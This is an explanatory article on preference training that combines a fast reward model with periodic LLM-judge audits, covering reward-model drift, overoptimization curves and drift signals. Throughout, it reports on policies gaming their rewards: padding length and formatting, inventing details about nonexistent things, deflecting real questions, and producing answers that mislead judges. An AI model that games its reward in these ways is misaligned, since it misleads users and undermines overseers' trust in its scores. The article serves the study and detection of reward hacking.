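# Combining a fast reward model with periodic LLM-judge audits in preference training

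## What is a preference loop with a fast reward model and occasional judge audits?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training shifts it toward answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate as better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as three steps. Developers fine-tune a model on examples, train a second model on human comparisons of answer pairs, and use the second model's scores to improve the first further.

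The policy is the model being trained, and each output it generates during training is a rollout. Each iteration of the preference loop generates rollouts, scores them by preference and updates the policy on the scores. A training run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A second model, the reward model, is fast enough to score every rollout, but it makes mistakes. Because training favours whatever scores well, it also reinforces outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A team may therefore add an audit, in which a stronger and slower language model, called an LLM judge, checks a sample of the rollouts.

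### The reward model and the judge

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts, sample two answers to each, and ask an annotator which is better. They then fit a model that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A beats C) = σ(r(A) − r(C)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

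Say the model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer C a score of 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 1.5 into an 82% chance that the annotator picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the annotator picked A, which changes the weights little, and 1.70 if the annotator picked C, which changes them much more.

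The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores 2.0 on one prompt need not be better than an answer that scores 1.0 on another.

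The reward model is fast because it processes the prompt and the finished answer in one pass and outputs a number, without generating any text. A judge that reasons before its verdict has to generate that reasoning token by token, often for hundreds or thousands of tokens. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compiles reported costs for both types and finds that scorers that generate text cost from about five to more than a hundred times as much as those that don't.

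The judge improves accuracy mostly where the reward model is weak. Xu and colleagues compared a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as judge. On ordinary chat comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench, the reward model was correct 95.8% of the time and the judge 95.5%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test whose answer pairs make style and content conflict, the reward model scored 44.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the judge scored 78.9%.

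Some of that gap must come from model size. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) held size fixed and found that reasoning also improved agreement with a much larger reference model. A Qwen3-8B judge picked the same answer as the reference on 79.8% of pairs when it answered at once and on 85.0% when it reasoned first. In versions fine-tuned to score single answers, agreement (on a scale where 100 is perfect) rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3 as average reasoning length grew from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens. The reference was itself a language model, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

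### One turn of the loop

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a small loop, with policies and reward models of one to two billion parameters. At each step, the system draws 64 new prompts and the policy writes eight rollouts for each. The reward model scores all 512 rollouts, and the system converts the scores into advantages and updates the policy. Over 600 steps, the reward model produces 307,200 scores for training alone, which helps explain the reluctance to replace it with a slow judge.

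Many loops subtract a KL penalty from each score before they compute advantages. The penalty is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is its starting point, x is the prompt and y is the output. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Wang and colleagues used a β of 0.005. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many codebases for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

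An advantage measures how much better an output scored than the other outputs to the same prompt. The method in Wang and colleagues' loop is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought into preference training. It compares each output with the average of the rest of its group. For K outputs with rewards r₁ to r_K,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

Take a group of four, with A and C from the example above and no KL penalty, to keep the arithmetic short:

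| Output | Reward-model score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 | +1.37 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.34 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.34 |
| D | −0.4 | 1.2 | −1.6 | −1.37 |

The last column uses the other common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two formulas side by side. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 0.8, and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.87. RLOO keeps the original scale, but GRPO's division puts every group on the same scale, so four nearly equal answers can produce advantages as large as those from four very different ones.

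The update then multiplies each output's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and averages over the group. This makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, with A's weight in the average four times B's. C becomes less likely despite its positive score because the group's average score was higher. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the full procedure as a protocol and notes that the group supplies its own baseline, so there is no need to train and store another model (a critic) to estimate one.

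For the audit, the system sends the judge a sample of the scored rollouts. Suppose the sample includes this group, and the judge, reasoning in writing, finds an invented citation in A. The judge ranks the outputs B, C, A, D, while the reward model ranked them A, B, C, D. The two scorers disagree on two of the six pairs, A against B and A against C, so the agreement rate for the group is 67%. One group is weak evidence, so the team pools many groups, compares their agreement rate with earlier audits, and either lets the run continue or stops it to investigate.

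### Reading the verdict or training on it

In a monitoring audit, the team records the judge's verdict on A but leaves the reward alone. A keeps its advantage of +1.6, and the policy becomes more likely to produce answers like it. In a reward audit, the system feeds the verdict back into training. If the verdict replaces A's score of 2.0 with −0.1, the advantages of the four outputs become −0.5, +1.1, +0.3 and −0.9. Changing A's score alters the update for all four outputs and reverses the sign of C's advantage.

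*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies policies that learn to satisfy an LLM judge. Here the scorer being monitored is itself the LLM judge, which is given a question and an answer but no answer key. To keep the monitoring strict, the researchers withhold the key from every prompt and training signal. They track the judge's pass rate minus the policy's true accuracy. If the pass rate rises and accuracy does not rise with it, the judge is passing answers that it should fail.

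*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested reward audits on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, trained for 20 rounds against an automatic checker that gave equal reward to correct answers and to a known type of cheat. Without audits, reward rose while correctness fell. Correctness reached 97.2% when the system audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct training, and 95.2% when it audited a random quarter of them. The researchers had built the cheats in from the start, so the figures are better read as proof that partial auditing can work than as a forecast for a real run.

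Wang and colleagues also ran reward audits, in which each rollout had a fixed chance of being audited. For audited rollouts, they replaced the reward model's score with a gold reward from two larger reward models, and subtracted a penalty if the original score had been far too high. They had used the gold reward to measure true quality in the runs without audits, but in the audited runs the policy was training on it, so they wrote that it was "no longer a neutral evaluator". They took their main result from two judges of a separate model family instead.

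A policy trained on any judge's verdicts moves toward whatever raises them, and exploiting the judge's errors raises them as reliably as improving the answers does. If the judge's approval later rises, the answers may be better or may only be better fitted to that judge, and the approval figures alone can't distinguish the two. Using audits only for monitoring doesn't fully avoid this problem, because a team that keeps only the checkpoints with good audit results is still selecting on the judge, though much more weakly than training does.

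Adding a second judge doesn't automatically restore independence either. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the large reference model never scored rollouts for reward, but the small judge that scored them had learned from the reference model's labels and written reasoning. After training, one eight-billion-parameter policy still produced outputs that misled both the reference model and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which had no part in the training. On this evidence, I'd treat independence as a matter of degree.

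### What moves when a reward model drifts

Reward-model drift is a growing gap between the reward model's scores and the intended judgement on the outputs it now scores. Despite the name, the reward model's weights are frozen in most of these loops, so the same answer gets the same score at step 1 and step 600. The answers it scores do change, because each update moves the policy somewhat further from the outputs of its starting point, which the reward model was trained on.

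Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this in terms of loss. Let θ° be the reward-model weights that best predict human choices between answers from the starting policy, and θ* the weights that would do so for answers from the policy at step i. Measured on the answers at step i,

loss(θ°) ≥ loss(θ*)

and equality typically holds only at the first step. More labels of the old kind do not help, since θ° is already the best fit that unlimited data of that kind could give. The argument does assume that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. It has to approximate, and it approximates best where its data lay.

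How much accuracy a reward model loses depends on how the answers shift. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites an experiment in which swapping random words into the answers cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Random swaps are a crude approximation of training, which moves answers specifically toward higher scores.

The definition includes the word "growing" to exclude standing errors in the reward model, which are worth fixing but are not drift. For example, Wang and colleagues found that their reward models barely penalised answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion, while the gold reward clearly penalised them. Training did not make the policies give such answers more often.

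A policy can also change during training without the reward coming to overstate its quality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it once, on answers from four other models, and froze it. They then logged the true correctness of all 25,600 rollouts in each run of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The questions had an answer key, and each run produced about a twelfth as many rollouts as Wang and colleagues' loop, so the result doesn't show what would happen in longer training on open-ended prompts.

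A fixed test set cannot show whether a frozen reward model has become less accurate on the policy's outputs. Because neither the test items nor the reward model changes, accuracy on the test stays the same however much the policy changes. An audit therefore has to use outputs from the current policy.

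## Why does a reward model stop measuring what it was built to measure?

Auditing current outputs can show that the reward model's scores increasingly disagree with the intended judgement, but it doesn't show why. There are four main causes. Training moves the policy away from the answers in the reward model's training data. It also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Users, prompts or the team's own standards can change while the reward model stays the same. Annotators can also change how they label. A team needs to know which cause is responsible, because new human labels correct for a policy that has moved but also include any change in how annotators label.

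### The policy moves away from the training data

Ackermann and colleagues' loss argument predicts this kind of drift, and they illustrated it with a toy task. Each "answer" is a point on a plane, the true reward is known, and the reward model is a tiny network. They measured accuracy as the share of answer pairs from the current policy that the reward model ranked correctly. Accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward first improved and then worsened.

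They then refitted the reward model to the same labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to produce. This made the reward model accurate near the current policy. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, the correction raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Part of that gain comes from a second change the method makes, to the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance. In a comparison with one run per variant, that change alone produced about 8 points of the 12-point gain in that comparison.

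### Training selects the reward model's errors

Training pushes a policy toward the answers its reward model scores highest. If the reward model greatly overrates one answer in a hundred, those answers will be rare in a random sample but common among the highest-scoring ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the policy's weights. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

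Part of this is ordinary noise. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, an answer that scores 3.0 has an expected quality of 2.4. Expected quality rises by 0.8 for each additional point of score, so this kind of noise can explain a gap between score and quality, but not a fall in quality as scores rise.

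Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to features that correlate with quality only in the training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy's answers keep getting longer after extra length stops helping.

Updating the reward model may help only briefly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a reward model that output only a score. Updates restored its agreement with the expert reward, but the policy still overoptimised against it within 200 steps in every iteration.

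### People and standards change

A frozen reward model also goes out of date when the intended judgement changes. A team may revise its guidelines to favour short answers, or new users may send prompts unlike those in the training data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) represents changing preferences by making the reward depend on time t, so r(x, a) for prompt x and answer a becomes r(x, a, t).

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how stable people's moral judgements are. In several sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Every session repeated the same six comparisons among others, and people changed their answers to these six 6% to 20% of the time on average. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew.

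Some participants had moved to a simpler rule with fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. A team would want to follow a considered change of mind and average out random variation, but the choices alone don't clearly distinguish the two. Choosing between kidney patients is also very different from rating chatbot answers, so the percentages may not apply to those ratings.

Changes in annotators are easier to detect when the items they label have correct answers. CIFAR-10H is a dataset of human image labels with an average accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found 18 annotators in it whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's changing state also distorts preference labels, and that the reward model learns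 the distortion.

Preference data gives clearer direct evidence that annotators are inconsistent than that their preferences change over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave on pairs of similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical.

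Inconsistent labels in the original training data cause errors that stay the same over time. Inconsistent labeling causes drift only if the team keeps retraining the reward model on labels from annotators whose habits are changing. If the team instead compares a frozen reward model with new labels, a change in how annotators label lowers agreement even when the answers and the intended standard are the same, and the team may blame the reward model.

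These changes in people usually take longer than a short training run. Wang and colleagues' 600-step runs each took less than nine hours and used frozen reward models, so their drift must come from the policy's movement and from selection of the reward model's errors. The controlled experiments below measure the combined effect of both.

### Where gold reward peaks

The measurement of overoptimization began with the work of Gao and colleagues. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a gold reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

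They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes overoptimization set in sooner.

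Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α / (2β) and R* = α² / (4β)

For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*

The paper shows its coefficients only in charts, so the following example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Its KL divergence follows from the number of candidates, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a particular n:

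| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Going from 147 candidates to 1,000 reduces the gain by only 0.05, but by 60,000 candidates a third of the gain is lost.

For RL, the peak's location is very sensitive to the constants. With α = 0.5, gold reward peaks at about 20 nats when β = 0.2 and at about 7 nats when β = 0.25. A team therefore can't calculate a stopping point in advance unless it has fitted the constants to gold measurements from a similar run.

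Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that its predictions held up to n = 60,000. They also found that β fell as the reward model grew, and that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The RL curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. Most of the RL runs also had no KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward model defines true quality, so the curves leave out any gap between human labels and what people want.

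### What the September 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the reward model's training data, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, KL})

where KL is the divergence that the policy is allowed. In their theoretical model, the gain has two limits. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best answers. And however far it moves, it can only pick out good answers that the comparisons provide information about. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the expected best of 2M draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(log M).

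The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons should raise it by only about 2.3 nats. A smaller budget leaves some possible improvement unused, while a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from √(log M) for that proxy, but √(log M) fit better for the two larger ones. As the number of pairs, M, grew 500-fold across the tested range, √(log M) grew by only about 40%.

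The revision also accounts for the amount of data and predicts how high the peak will be, but it doesn't describe how quality falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues tested the revision with best-of-n and with a method that reweights answers from the starting policy, but not with policy training or human preferences.

It also isn't yet a usable stopping rule for RL. Wang and colleagues' policies ended 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, while the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train their reward models was about 8 to 10. Gao and colleagues had already warned against comparing KL divergence across methods, because RL produces a much larger divergence for the same improvement.

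### Rent and the capture index

Wang and colleagues measured how much of a trained policy's rising score reflected better answers. They trained Qwen and Llama policies against reward models built on Qwen or Llama, with three runs for each of the four pairings. They used the average score from two eight-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. They expressed all scores in standard deviations of the scores for the starting policies' outputs.

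They call the part of a score that gold reward doesn't support "rent", after the economic term for income that someone gains without creating matching value:

rent = proxy reward − gold reward

The capture index is the share of the proxy gain since the start of training that gold reward doesn't support:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

Suppose that halfway through a run the proxy reward has risen by 1.6 and the gold reward by 1.2. The capture index is then 1 − 1.2/1.6 = 0.25. By the end, the proxy reward is up by 2.0 and the gold reward is still up by only 1.2, so the index is 0.40. No net gain in gold reward matched the proxy gain in the second half, but the index is well below 1 because it averages over the whole run. It exceeds 1 only if the gold reward ends below its starting value.

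In the runs without audits, the final index, which is the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold reward, was between 0.41 and 0.66. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher values for Llama policies to a weaker starting policy, which left less real improvement available through RL.

| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
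|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RL | none | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before RL | none | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The last column comes from about 300 questions about nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model almost always made up an answer. Those trained against the Llama reward model mostly deflected, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. They did the same with real factual questions.

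The reward models' scores explain much of this, but not all. On the starting policies' outputs, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty. The Llama reward model did not favour invented details on the Qwen policy's outputs, but it scored them 0.56 standard deviations higher on the Llama policy's outputs. The Llama policy still learned to deflect. The comparison between invention and honesty did not include scores for deflection, so a test of one known weakness may not predict what a policy will learn.

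Formatting and length accounted for part of the added rent. Wang and colleagues used rules to remove formatting from answers without changing the words, then scored the answers again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when the policy and reward model were both Qwen, 8% for the Llama policy with the Qwen reward model, and at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Length was associated with another 14% to 30%, although that estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. In one pairing, average answer length rose from 218 to 847 tokens. Together, formatting and length account for at most about half of the added rent, so correcting for both would leave much of it in place.

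More preference data helped in a separate best-of-64 test, where the average capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. This is the same direction as Aouad and colleagues' result, but it comes from selecting among the starting policies' answers, not from RL.

### What a plateau hides

Gold reward in Wang and colleagues' runs stopped rising but didn't collapse. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, it peaked at step 370, then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. That run's capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. If the reward model's errors had been only independent noise, as in the simple formula above, the index would have stayed constant.

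Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is thin. Gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak in a single exploratory run with a weaker penalty, and by at most 0.007 in single runs with stronger penalties. Gao and colleagues' curve is also nearly flat around its peak, so some of the runs might have declined with more training.

In other setups the gold score falls, so a team can't count on a plateau. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with rewards based on written criteria and tested them on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a four-billion-parameter policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from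 803 to 502.

A team that watches only for a fall in quality will miss a plateau. In Wang and colleagues' four pairings, quality dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from peak to end, so a rule that stopped training at a larger drop would have let every pairing run to the end. A stricter rule would raise false alarms. When Wang and colleagues simulated noisy curves with no real decline, subtracting the last value from the highest gave an average "loss" of 0.09. Smoothing the curves first cut this to 0.02.

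Failing to notice the plateau wastes compute and can also hide harm, because average quality can hold steady or improve while particular behaviours get much worse. For the Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model, gold reward on general prompts, which included few unanswerable questions, was higher at the end of training than at the start. Over the same training, the share of simple factual questions it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

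## Which signals show that a reward model has drifted?

Some signs of drift appear in numbers the training run already produces, so checking them takes almost no extra work. Others require a judge, and the slowest come from users after release. The training numbers show that the policy's outputs have changed, but only a second assessment of those outputs can show that the reward model now scores them wrongly.

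### Signals that need no judge

Every run logs its mean reward and KL divergence. Both rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on unnoticed measurement failures, concludes that the two curves, even together, don't show when quality has fallen.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). Three frontier models that had no part in training graded the same answers as a reference. With a weak training grader, the reference score peaked mid-training, while the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint.

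A low KL divergence doesn't rule out exploitation either. Suppose the starting policy flatters the user in one answer in a hundred, and training makes it flatter every time but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, a small fraction of what Wang, Du and colleagues' policies reached. A sudden jump in the reward or the KL divergence is worth investigating, but easier prompts can also raise the reward, and a higher learning rate can also raise the KL divergence.

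**Length and formatting.** A rise in average output length can mean that the policy is gaining reward by writing more, but it can also mean that the prompts got harder or the answers got better. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong grader, frontier models compared the trained policy with its starting point on seven-point scales. They rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. A length curve can't separate the gain in completeness from the other two losses. Comparing answers of similar length helps. If reward has stopped rising within each length band, most of the recent gain comes from length.

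Counting headings, bullets and bold text can detect a spreading template, though some lists are needed, as in step-by-step instructions. The counts miss any habit they weren't designed to measure, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares chasing such habits one by one to whack-a-mole. They would have revealed little in Wang, Du and colleagues' runs with the Llama reward model, where formatting accounted for almost none of the added rent.

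A change in the distribution of reward scores can be a sign of drift. If a policy settles on one highly scored template, its scores bunch together near the top. If it finds an exploit that works on only some prompts, a second cluster of high scores may appear. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) gave an anomaly detector the mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (weight of the tails) of the rewards, along with measures of trend and sudden change. Together with five other detectors, it caught 81.7% of the episodes that experts had labelled as reward hacking, and 78.4% of the alarms were correct. The tasks included Atari games and simulated robots, and two of the other detectors used a known true objective, which preference training lacks. Scores also bunch together when a policy has mastered the easy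 prompts, and a behaviour that spreads slowly may never look anomalous.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal representation of each answer instead of the answer's score. The researchers measure the share of answers that lie statistically far from the starting policy's answers, and report that this share rises as reward hacking emerges. But a much better answer may also lie far from the starting policy's answers.

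**The reward model's own uncertainty.** Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a smaller score difference means lower confidence in the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 0.2 implies only 55% confidence. Falling confidence may mean that the reward model has become worse at distinguishing better answers from worse ones. It may also mean that the policy's answers have become more alike, which shrinks the differences even if the ranking is as good as before. Low confidence also can't reveal cases where the reward model is confidently wrong. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that unfamiliar inputs changed how well confidence matched accuracy, and that unfamiliar answers mattered more than unfamiliar prompts. The same confidence may therefore correspond to a different accuracy later in the run.

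**A second reward model** can score each output with only one more fast pass. If the two models rank a pair of outputs differently, at least one is wrong, though some disagreement is harmless, for example if one model learned from annotators who liked shorter answers. The comparison misses errors that both models make. Comparing Wang, Du and colleagues' two reward models would have exposed the preference for invented details on the Qwen policy's outputs, where only one model had it, but not on the Llama policy's outputs, where both did.

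**The self-internalization gap.** Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that uses only the policy. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The system then calculates how probable those same answers are without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. Across four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference score and peaked within 100 steps of it. Measuring the gap requires written criteria, so a team whose reward model was trained only on preference pairs has nothing to put in the instructions. The gap also can't reveal a fault in the criteria.

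### Why accuracy on the old test pairs stays constant

A frozen reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs stays the same while training changes the mixture of answers it has to score.

Suppose it picks the better answer in 90% of ordinary pairs, but in only 50% of pairs where a polished template hides a difference in content. If template pairs make up 5% of the held-out set, accuracy there is

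0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%

If training raises their share to 80% of the pairs that the policy now produces, accuracy on current outputs is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 50% = 58%

The reward model would still score 88% on the original test, which is why *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls overoptimization hard to detect without labelled examples of the kinds of output the policy is exploring.

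### The agreement rate on fresh outputs

*D2PO* (2024) measured how a reward model's accuracy on current outputs changes during policy training. The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 preferences and froze it. Throughout policy training, they sampled pairs of new rollouts and counted how often the reward model and the gold reward preferred the same one. Agreement fell in most settings and at some points was about 50%, no better than guessing. The fall was clearest in a word-collecting task and in arithmetic. These experiments used policies of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large chat models.

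A low agreement rate between the reward model and the judge can signal drift only if the rate was higher at the start. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model that matched human labels on only 56% of pairs from the team's own language model, and attributes this to training data from other models. A team therefore needs to audit the starting policy for comparison. The rate can also fall without drift, because the prompts or the judge changed or because the policy's answers have become so similar that any two scorers would often disagree about them.

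The reward model's agreement with the judge can recover while the reward model is still wrong. Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus to answers in a certain style, and a share p of answers has that style. The bonus can change the ranking only when exactly one answer in a pair has the style, which happens in 2p(1 − p) of pairs. That is half of all pairs at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. At p = 1, the bonus cancels out of every comparison, although it still inflates the mean reward. A team can catch this by having both the reward model and the judge compare current answers with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts.

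### Two judges every 20 steps

Tracking average scores over time also makes an inflated mean visible. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked average scores from two language-model judges. GPT-4o mini, the proxy judge, supplied the training reward by grading answers against rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, comes from a different developer and costs 20 times as much per token. The proxy was a cheap language-model judge rather than a reward model that outputs a number in one pass, but it had the same role in training.

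The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical or science questions. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark with its own rubrics. Two of the quantities that the researchers tracked measure the disagreement:

- The **proxy-gold gap** is the proxy judge's score minus the gold judge's score.
- The **overclaim fraction** is the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects.

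If "underclaim" is the share that only the gold judge accepts, then for simple pass rates

gap = overclaim − underclaim

At step 600, the largest medical policy passed 87.7% of criteria according to the proxy judge and 48.7% according to the gold judge, a gap of 39.0 points. Overclaim (criteria that only the proxy judge passed) was 41.5%, and underclaim (criteria that only the gold judge passed) was 2.5%. Nearly all the errors were therefore overclaims. If more had been underclaims, the two kinds of error would have partly cancelled in the gap, but the overclaim fraction would still have shown the overclaims.

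As the medical gold score peaked and declined, the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. The science gold score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

The proposed mitigation removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and evaluation still uses the full rubric. A template that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then earns its reward only on some steps. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the eight-billion-parameter policy, in percent or percentage points:

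| Criteria dropped | Medical: gold score | Medical: gap | Medical: overclaim | Science: gold score | Science: gap | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. Dropping half the criteria didn't help the smallest policy on medical questions, and the largest policy did slightly worse with 60% dropped than with no dropout.

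Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points of gold score in six comparisons, but almost every setting had only one run. For the four-billion-parameter medical policy, two runs with ordinary dropout averaged 23.1 and 26.2, and two with block dropout averaged 25.9 and 25.1. The two ordinary dropout runs had the same setup but differed by about three points, which is more than any of the medical gains in the table, though less than the science gains.

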